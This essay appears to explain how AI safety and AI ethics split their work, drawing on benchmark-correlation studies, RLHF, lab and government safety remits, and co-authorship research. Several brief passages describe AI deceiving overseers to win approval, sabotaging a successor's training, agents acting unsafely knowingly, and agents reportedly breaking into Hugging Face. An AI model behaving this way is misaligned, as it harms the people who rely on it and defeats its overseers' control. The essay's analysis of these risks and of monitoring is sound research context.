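1. *Score the models on capability.* They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The scores form a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.
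2. *Reduce the 12 scores to one.* They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. If *w* is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*Bw*)ᵢ. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for the strongest.
3. *Compare capability with safety.* They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability.

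The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. For *n* models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. If two rankings of four models differ only in that two neighbours swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 80%.

Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 81.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability probably measures much the same thing as a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

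| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | It answers questions about social groups when given enough information | 76.8% |
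| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It doesn't favour American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | It doesn't fall back on stereotypes when information is missing | −37.3% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
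| WMDP | It lacks knowledge that is useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capabilities. These benchmarks included tests of alignment with human preferences and tests that researchers use for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on the three main bias tests had low correlations with capabilities. Defining safety research as work that doesn't merely raise general capabilities therefore doesn't separate it from AI ethics, because research on bias fits that definition more clearly than some research that safety researchers consider central to their field.

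Whether the bias benchmark BBQ measures more than general capability depends on which of its two versions is used. In one version, a question might describe a theft by one of two people and ask who did it, without giving enough information to tell. An unbiased model should reply that it can't tell, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to do so. The other version adds the missing information, so the model mostly needs to read carefully. BBQ includes this easier version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, which Ren and colleagues consider a mistake.

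Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A property can also be important even if its correlation is high. False medical advice, for example, is dangerous even if larger models give less of it. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain or get worse.

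Correlations across models can also be misleading about a technique applied to a single model. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, but it also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5%. It may still be a fair way to compare two methods of correcting the same model's overconfidence. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers tend to forget such restrictions once a score becomes popular. They recommend a measure that does not reward accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%.

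The results for bias are less certain than the strongest correlations. Discrim-Eval's measured correlation was 33%, but with only 26 models the rough 95% range runs from about −10% to 65%, so the true figure could be well above the 40% line. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the models came from the same few families. Hendrycks had helped create some of the benchmarks in the study, but this doesn't seem to have skewed the results in their favor, since ETHICS, one of his, has one of the highest correlations.

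### What later studies found

Several 2026 studies examined agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They partly support the 2024 results of Ren and colleagues, who suggested that benchmarks of moral knowledge track capability more than benchmarks of behaviour do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent-safety benchmarks, describes several cases in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. The review also cites preliminary evidence that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

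By contrast, on *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, more capable models generally behaved more safely, especially proprietary ones. But this comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so it doesn't measure overall reliability. Greater capability didn't guarantee safety either, because some models still acted on unchecked assumptions.

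*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) suggests why the results differ. It found a correlation between capability and safety of about −45% among its first 21 models, 7% among 19 models added later, and −16% among all 40. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on which organisation made them. The correlation therefore depends on the models in the sample as well as the benchmark, and probably on how developers trained those models.

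These studies are mainly about what agents do, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2024 figures for bias. Those figures come from models that are now more than two years old. A bias benchmark that didn't track capability then might do so now, if developers have since trained their best models to do well on it. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking benchmarks as training methods change.

### Learning from human feedback

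The same technique can serve a fairness aim and a catastrophe aim. In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In a common version, the scores are meant to satisfy

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises as A's score increases relative to the other. Finally, developers train the original model to give answers that get high scores.

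A developer can use the same formula and training program to make a chatbot treat ethnic groups alike and to stop it from helping someone engineer a pathogen. Only the requests and the raters' instructions need to change. Suppose the chatbot helps landlords choose tenants. For equal treatment, raters compare pairs of replies about the same applicant and choose the one that judges the applicant's income and references and ignores ethnicity. To prevent help with pathogens, they compare replies to requests for laboratory instructions and choose refusals.

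The technique's weaknesses also affect both aims. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to the alternative, A's score will be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A model that only maximises the score will give answer A every time, even if the other 20% find it insulting. This is a problem for fairness when the outvoted raters belong to the group that the answer is about. Hendrycks and colleagues include learning the values of different stakeholders among their research directions, and progress on that could help.

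Raters can also be wrong about facts they can't check. A landlord might get a persuasive but false explanation for a biased recommendation, and a laboratory might get a false assurance that an experiment is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that advanced systems could learn to deceive people because deception earns approval. More capable chat models were found to be more sycophantic, which may be evidence for this. But human feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same pattern in base models, which haven't yet been trained on it.

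Learning from human feedback also makes chatbots generally more useful, since people prefer competent answers. Under CAIS's rule, a project that used the technique to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably be in scope, while one that used it to make the model better at programming would not. So we can't classify the technique as safety or capabilities research without knowing what someone wants to do with it.

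Roytburg and Miller see similar overlaps elsewhere. AI ethics researchers work on transparency so that people can understand decisions about them, and safety researchers work on interpretability, which examines how a model works inside. Both are trying to make models less opaque, but the overlap is limited. A diagram of a model's internal workings might help an engineer find a backdoor but be useless to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

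### Turning ethics into something engineers can build

Roytburg and Miller use the term "Scoping Argument" for a common complaint that the recommendations of AI ethics are often hard to build into a training pipeline, the series of steps by which developers turn data into a finished model. An engineer told that a model should promote "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in the code. Roytburg and Miller don't endorse or reject the argument, but they think it helps explain why AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together.

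The complaint is justified for some recommendations, but researchers have turned many ideas of fairness into exact measures. Choosing between them is harder. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay it. A perfectly accurate program would approve exactly these people, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If the bank requires the program to accept half of each group, the program has to refuse at least 100 people in group A who would repay and approve at least 100 in group B who would not.

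An engineer could write either requirement in a few lines of code. No experiment will show which one is fairer, because that depends on questions such as whether past discrimination explains the difference in repayment and who should bear the cost of correcting it. Once the bank has chosen a requirement, however, whether the program meets it is a factual question.

Safety researchers make similar choices. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that these benchmarks are normative, meaning they involve judgements about what is good or bad. GPT-5 does better than the much older GPT-2 on an ordinary test of ability, but a safety benchmark may rank GPT-5 lower because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Similarly, WMDP gives models a lower score for knowing about dangerous biology, some of which a vaccine researcher might also need. Counting that knowledge as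 a danger may well be right, but it requires a judgement about whether preventing attacks matters more than helping with vaccines.

The 2021 agenda also includes aims as vague as "justice". Hendrycks and colleagues want systems to learn about wellbeing, good judgement and meaningful experiences, which they admit are hard to define and measure. They treat the difficulty as a reason for more research and accept that some of it will have to be philosophical. It would be inconsistent to include wellbeing on these terms but exclude fairness for being hard to specify.

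The complaint is stronger when a recommendation isn't about the model. Researchers in AI ethics may propose that people rejected by a program should be able to appeal to a human, or that a city should ask residents before it buys the program. Changing the training data won't provide either. But rules for virus laboratories also aren't about the model, and they could do as much to prevent a pandemic as anything an engineer does to a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues consider policy and governance "integral to safe deployment", but leave them out of their technical agenda because they expect most of their readers to be engineers.

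## How laboratories, funders and governments divide the work

An organisation that leaves a problem out of its safety work may have assigned it to another team, or may have excluded it altogether. Both can look the same in a mission statement, so we have to check whether the organisation names someone else to do the work, and whether that team can do much about the problem.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

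OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team was separate because learning from human feedback won't work on a system so much smarter than people that they can't reliably judge its answers. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. It would check its safety tests by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the tests detected them.

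OpenAI described this as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, discrimination and addiction. The boundary therefore depended on how capable the system was, and only indirectly on how much harm it might do. Economic disruption or a pandemic started with a chatbot's help could easily be societal in scale, but other people at OpenAI were responsible for those risks.

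The announcement described a division of labour but specified computing power only for the new team, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had staffed the other work well.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the new team less than a year after announcing it and promising it resources. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The remaining members joined other research groups, so alignment research at OpenAI continued without a separate team for superintelligence.

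OpenAI has since divided its policies by the severity of the harm, and reserves the Preparedness Framework for the most severe risks. That framework no longer covers persuasion, but the company still works on it under its governance framework, as harmful manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach in much more detail. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity.

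They don't give a number for this because they think society should decide which harms are severe. But they exclude harms that happen regularly, so a self-driving car crash doesn't count as severe, since people die in ordinary car crashes all the time.

They concentrate on severe harm because some of it must be prevented in advance, a reason that has little to do with expected value. For most risks, they recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a product in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and fixes what goes wrong. This avoids burdensome precautions against problems that never occur, but it cannot be used for a disaster that humanity might not recover from. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation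 before the first test.

This is a good reason for treating severe harm separately, but it doesn't imply that other harms matter less. Shah and colleagues write that other risks are also important, but their strategy for those risks works only if someone notices the harm. An employer could audit its own hiring model carefully and never notice that nine other employers were rejecting the same people.

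The paper then divides risks into four areas, according to what would help to prevent them:

- *Misuse* is harm that a user intends and the developer doesn't. A hacker might use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment* is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that it knows to be wrong but that its human overseers will accept.
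- *Mistakes* are harms that the system causes without knowing it. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks* come from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems. Nobody could have prevented the harm just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

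Google DeepMind's paper covers misuse and misalignment, which need different remedies because the adversary is different. To prevent misuse, the company first tests whether a model can help someone do severe harm. If it can, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricts who can use it, protects it from theft, and then has a team try to break these defences.

With misalignment, the threat comes from the model itself. Developers first try to train the model to pursue the right goals, using other AI systems to help people spot its errors. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who may be disloyal.

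Under the severity threshold for misuse, a developer adds the special safeguards only when a model could help cause severe harm. The ability to write a convincing fraudulent email wouldn't meet that threshold, so preventing everyday harm of this kind would require a different reason and probably a different policy.

### What Google DeepMind leaves out, and why

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well. Thorough testing will find many accidental failures, but an adversary looks for whatever the tests missed, so defences that stop an attacker should usually stop accidents too. More capable systems should also make fewer mistakes, and many people are already working on capabilities.

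This resembles the rule that safety researchers should avoid problems that will shrink as models improve. But Shah and colleagues mention two exceptions. An AI system doing original science might invent something very destructive without recognising the danger, and armies might use AI when the stakes are extreme because they fear falling behind rivals.

Structural risks are left out for different reasons. Each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, and people may first have to settle through politics what would count as a solution. An AI developer can't do this alone. The paper's examples include misinformation, growing inequality, surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power, AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and a gradual loss of human control, for which the paper cites Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues.

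Shah and colleagues mostly leave structural risks to future work, although they acknowledge that these are a much bigger category than the others and that governance is "equally if not more important" than technical work. They expect some indirect benefit from their own research, since a regulator could set more demanding rules if developers knew how to make models follow them. The size of the harm can't be what excludes structural risks, because one of them, gradual disempowerment, could be an existential catastrophe. The flash crash of 2010 would also count as a structural risk.

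The paper also defers some of the most extreme technical risks, including new dangers from superintelligence. Two years earlier, OpenAI had created its Superalignment team to study those dangers. Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI capabilities to improve without sudden large jumps, so they think they can prepare for the next few stages and leave later ones until there is more evidence. If that assumption is wrong, they will have postponed some of the most important work.

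The paper's first example of misalignment is a case of bias, a program that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include it. A system "knows" a reason for its output if the reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. If part of the model lowers an applicant's score because of ethnicity, researchers could in principle find that part by examining the model.

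If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, the paper classes the joke as a mistake, because nobody told the chatbot about the funeral and the cause of the harm therefore lies outside the system. By the same definition, a biased loan program and a machine that deceives its overseers have the same kind of fault, one that lies inside the system. The paper concentrates on the deceptive machine because a system that pursues long-term goals is harder to correct and could do severe harm. Bias is therefore part of the technical problem but usually not severe enough to be the paper's focus.

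Google DeepMind's main plan for technical safety has no method for harms that arise from many systems together. The company may still study the subjects the plan leaves out, since a research agenda doesn't list everything a company does. For two of the structural risks, the plan cites *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which researchers at the same company led.

### Anthropic's policies and teams

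Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean risks of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses separate documents to address the numerical definitions in laws such as California's SB 53.

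The policy sets out four thresholds at which a developer would need stronger protections:

- AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI systems can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded group would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors.
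- AI systems can fully automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

The policy's sabotage threshold would cover a system that secretly altered its successor, even if this harmed nobody for years, because the sabotage raised the chance of a later catastrophe. A single-incident rule could miss such a case.

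Anthropic divides the work clearly. It keeps its scaling policy narrow to focus on the measures that matter most for the worst risks. The company writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and says it addresses others through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains rules for customers. Some apply to everyone, and others apply to particular products, such as chatbots and services for children, or to uses with a higher risk of harm "to individuals". Its Safeguards team monitors use and enforces the rules. In an update to the policy, Anthropic also confirmed that it restricts surveillance, profiling and biometric monitoring, which are familiar subjects in AI ethics.

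The two policies overlap in enforcement, so the company separates the risks less in daily practice than in its documents. The scaling policy recommends that developers quickly detect and act on violations of their usage policies to prevent people from building weapons with AI help. The software and staff that catch fraudsters may therefore also help catch someone asking about pathogens.

Anthropic's *Research* page lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, economic research and societal impacts, and a "Frontier Red Team" that studies what the newest models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. It calls Societal Impacts "a technical research team that explores how AI is used in the real world", so Anthropic evidently considers research on society to be technical work too. In another document, Anthropic lists discrimination, child safety and election integrity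 among the areas it studies outside its scaling policy.

In March 2026, Anthropic brought three of these teams, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, together in the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, according to its announcement. *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026) dates the launch to 11 March. The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. It includes both people who test whether a model could help an attacker and people who study its effect on jobs, but not the alignment and interpretability teams.

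The difference between catastrophic and other risks is clearer in what Anthropic has to do about them. Under the scaling policy, it publishes Risk Reports that assess whether the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the dangers, and it aims to have outside experts review the reports. The Usage Policy mainly governs what customers do. Suppose Anthropic's researchers found that its model gave worse financial advice to one ethnic group. No customer would have broken a rule, and the model would be far below the thresholds in the scaling policy. The company could still correct the model, and might well do so under commercial pressure, but neither policy sets a level of bias at which it must act.

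Anthropic also separates what one company can do from what requires the whole industry. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The current version includes recommendations for all developers that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that an attacker who wants to misuse AI can switch to a less secure system if one company turns them away. Both companies leave the problem of competition between developers largely to governments, although that competition may determine how much of their own safety work gets done.

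### University groups and funders

University groups often define safety without referring to scale. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, aims to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. A system could fail to be beneficial by harming one person or everyone, so this aim covers both. Russell takes catastrophe seriously, as his work with Critch shows, but researchers can pursue the centre's stated goal without sharing that concern.

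The Stanford Center for AI Safety aims to develop rigorous methods for building safe and trustworthy systems and for establishing confidence in how they behave. Its researchers study subjects such as self-driving cars and aircraft, where a single crash counts as a safety failure. Its work is therefore closer to traditional safety engineering, and to the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, than to research defined by harm to society.

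A funder can influence the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics more than a research group can, because it decides which projects happen. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. The areas included attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, models that pretend to be aligned, and ways to examine models' inner workings, but not fairness.

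The list didn't forbid applicants from studying bias, and some of the methods could help with it. A researcher who learns to find hidden goals in a model might use the same technique to find the part of a model that lowers a loan applicant's score. But an applicant whose project was mainly about fair lending would have had to present it as something else or apply elsewhere. The funder's list therefore divided the work only if another funder would support that project.

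In the UK, part of the money came from the government through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects that combine technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination. The challenge became an important part of the government's explanation for changing the remit of the country's AI safety institute.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety. eWeek later reported that the institute's original aim was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. But according to Meyer (2025), in practice it mainly addressed dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligent system, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias.

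On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology that it would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

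Kyle also wrote that dangers might come from AI models themselves, not only from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's work after the name change.

The institute's new remit includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which makes it hard to describe as a focus on societal-scale risk. Most frauds harm one person or company. A biased program used by every bank in the country could harm millions, but the remit leaves it out. The included risks are alike mainly in that they involve crime or threaten national security, and a bank that uses a biased program may intend no harm.

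Officials disagreed with critics about how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025), and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those worried by the decision, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Hogarth may be right about where most of the staff's effort had gone. But the institute could previously have chosen to expand its work on bias, and it probably won't now that its minister has told it not to focus on the subject.

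In his letter, Kyle says his department would deal with the excluded subject, bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that they are using AI responsibly. This makes the change a division of labour, at least formally. But the institute's special strength is testing the most advanced models directly, and neither of the other programmes does this as Kyle describes them. The government may therefore have moved responsibility for bias without moving the ability to test for it.

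### The US institute

A few months later, on 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would remain part of NIST, the US standards body. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems.

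Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for harmful foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries. MeriTalk also quoted his political reason, that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

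"Demonstrable" could exclude a lot if officials took it literally. Google DeepMind's researchers justify work on severe harm by arguing that we can't wait to see it happen. In 2025, a centre limited to risks it could already demonstrate would have had a weak case for studying whether AI agents might escape human control. The case became much stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a centre that had waited for such an incident would have had less time to prepare for it.

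Observers disagreed about what the American change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

MacKenzie and Carvao are partly describing different things. Tests for cyber and biological dangers remained a priority, which supports MacKenzie. Carvao is right that CAISI's stated purpose had changed, since it was now also supposed to help the industry grow. That could affect what happens when a test reveals a danger but a delay would be expensive.

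It is less clear in the United States than in Britain who handles other risks, such as bias and misinformation. NIST planned for CAISI to work with the agency's other AI programmes, which could include people who study bias, but cooperation doesn't make any one programme responsible for that work. Lutnick's remarks about censorship gave little encouragement to anyone who hoped to expand work on misinformation.

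### A report that covers both

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads, uses the word "safety" more broadly. Its 2025 edition discussed bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two kinds of AI malfunction. The 2026 edition covers fraud, fake intimate images, and effects on jobs and human autonomy, as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

Governments can agree to this breadth partly because the report reviews evidence and doesn't allocate staff or money. Kyle cited the 2025 edition in the same letter where he put bias outside his institute's focus. The two positions are consistent, because one organisation can accept that a risk is real and still leave it to another.

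The UK government and Anthropic come closest to dividing the work, because each names who will deal with the harms it leaves out. Google DeepMind comes closer to simply excluding structural risks, at least in its technical plan. Some of these risks could damage a whole society, so a remit can leave out societal-scale harms as well as everyday ones. Harms that build up through many companies' products are especially likely to be no one's responsibility, since each company can correctly say that it couldn't prevent them alone.

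| Organisation | Inside the safety remit | Who handles the rest | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Control of AI systems much smarter than people | Other work at OpenAI, including on misuse and bias | Human feedback won't work on systems that people can't reliably judge |
| Google DeepMind, in the plan by Shah and colleagues | Severe harm from misuse and misalignment | Ordinary safety engineering for mistakes; new norms, institutions and future research for structural risks | Severe harm requires precautions in advance; a developer can't solve structural risks alone |
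| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | The Usage Policy, the Safeguards team and Societal Impacts | To keep the policy focused on the worst risks |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and dangers from the models themselves | Kyle's department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance | To concentrate on serious risks with security implications |
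| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since 2025 | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; foreign influence | Possibly other NIST programmes, with no clear assignment | To protect national security without holding back innovation |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Individual and large-scale harms, from fraud to loss of control | Governments and companies decide who acts | To give policymakers a shared review of the evidence |

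## How separate the two fields are, and how much work bias and everyday misuse receive

Harms that neither companies nor governments are responsible for addressing could still get attention if AI safety and AI ethics researchers worked closely together. Roytburg and Miller measured how often they do by looking at co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields write about. It is harder to measure whether bias and everyday misuse get too little research, because a harm that one field ignores may be the other field's main subject.

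### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing, and the others were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They identified relevant papers using 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology".

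Keywords alone let in many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had chosen as examples of safety, ethics or neither, the ethics keywords had a false-positive rate of 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and reject papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

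Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that come from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as safety papers, those that score 0 as ethics papers, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, by combining all of that author's papers.

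They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors. Of the links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

### Why the overall figure is higher than each field's own

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. It looks like a mistake for the overall figure to be higher than both, but it follows from the way they seem to have counted. For every 100 links between the fields, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

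| Links counted | Within one field | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 491 | 591 | 83.1% |
| Links involving a safety researcher | 277 | 377 | 73.5% |
| Links involving an ethics researcher | 214 | 314 | 68.2% |

All three rows include the same 100 links between the fields, but the top row compares them with both fields' internal links combined. The lower figures are closer to what a typical researcher would notice. More than a quarter of the links involving a safety researcher are with someone in ethics, so the fields are far from isolated from each other.

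This calculation allows only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted mixed authors. They can't have left them out, because there would then be no links between the fields. Someone whose papers are all purely about safety can't have written one with someone whose papers are all purely about ethics. They almost certainly assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps the side with more keywords. A person who wrote six papers on jailbreaks and four on racial bias would then count only as a safety researcher.

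Sorting people this way makes the fields look more separate than they are, since half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both. But a single ethics keyword in one abstract, such as "transparency" or "AI regulation", is enough to classify a safety researcher as a mixed author.

More seriously, the labels come from the same papers as the links. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also moves both of their scores towards safety. For someone with only two papers, one joint paper may supply half of the evidence about their field. The method itself therefore produces some of the 83.1%.

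Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among the authors, and the real network was far more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between an author's label and their joint papers, so the check can't show how much of the division comes from that connection. A fairer test would label each author in a pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without the other.

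We also have little to compare the figure with. Most researchers write papers with others in their own speciality, and computer vision and speech recognition might be just as separate from each other. The study is good evidence that most collaboration happens within each field, but it doesn't show that this separation is unusual.

### The people who connect the fields

Even if two researchers have never worked together, a chain of co-authors may connect them. If Ana wrote a paper with Ben, and Ben wrote one with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and checked who was on them. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%. (The paper's abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.)

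This concentration has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the connections. In almost any network of co-authors, a few people write with so many others that most chains pass through them. The concentration therefore doesn't show that contact between the fields depends on a few unusual people who work in both.

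Removing the best-connected authors made the fields more separate. The share of links within one field rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. Those 400 people are nearly 9% of the authors, so losing that many to retirement is unlikely.

The distances between researchers suggest a weaker division than the headline figure does:

| Pair of researchers | Connected within three steps | Within five | Within seven |
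|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a random safety researcher within five steps than another ethics researcher, so AI ethics is evidently not a closed group. Its lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists may have few co-authors in common. Within seven steps, the share of pairs that are connected differs by only one percentage point between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs, which is not statistically significant.

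Co-authorship is also only one form of contact. Roytburg and Miller chose not to count citations, so their network would miss a safety researcher who reads every paper on fairness but never writes with fairness researchers. They excluded preprints too, which removes much of the newest work in AI safety. We can't tell whether this makes the fields look more or less separate, because preprints from AI companies may have authors from several teams or may come from small groups that rarely work with outsiders.

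### What each field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025. They agreed on a list of 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three kinds of risk.

They found several subjects studied almost exclusively in one field. In ethics, these include algorithms that manage workers, environmental harm, data collected without people's consent, and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. In safety, they include AI agents that collude with one another, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and agents whose reward signal someone has tampered with. Safety researchers also study whether a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is what actually produced the answer.

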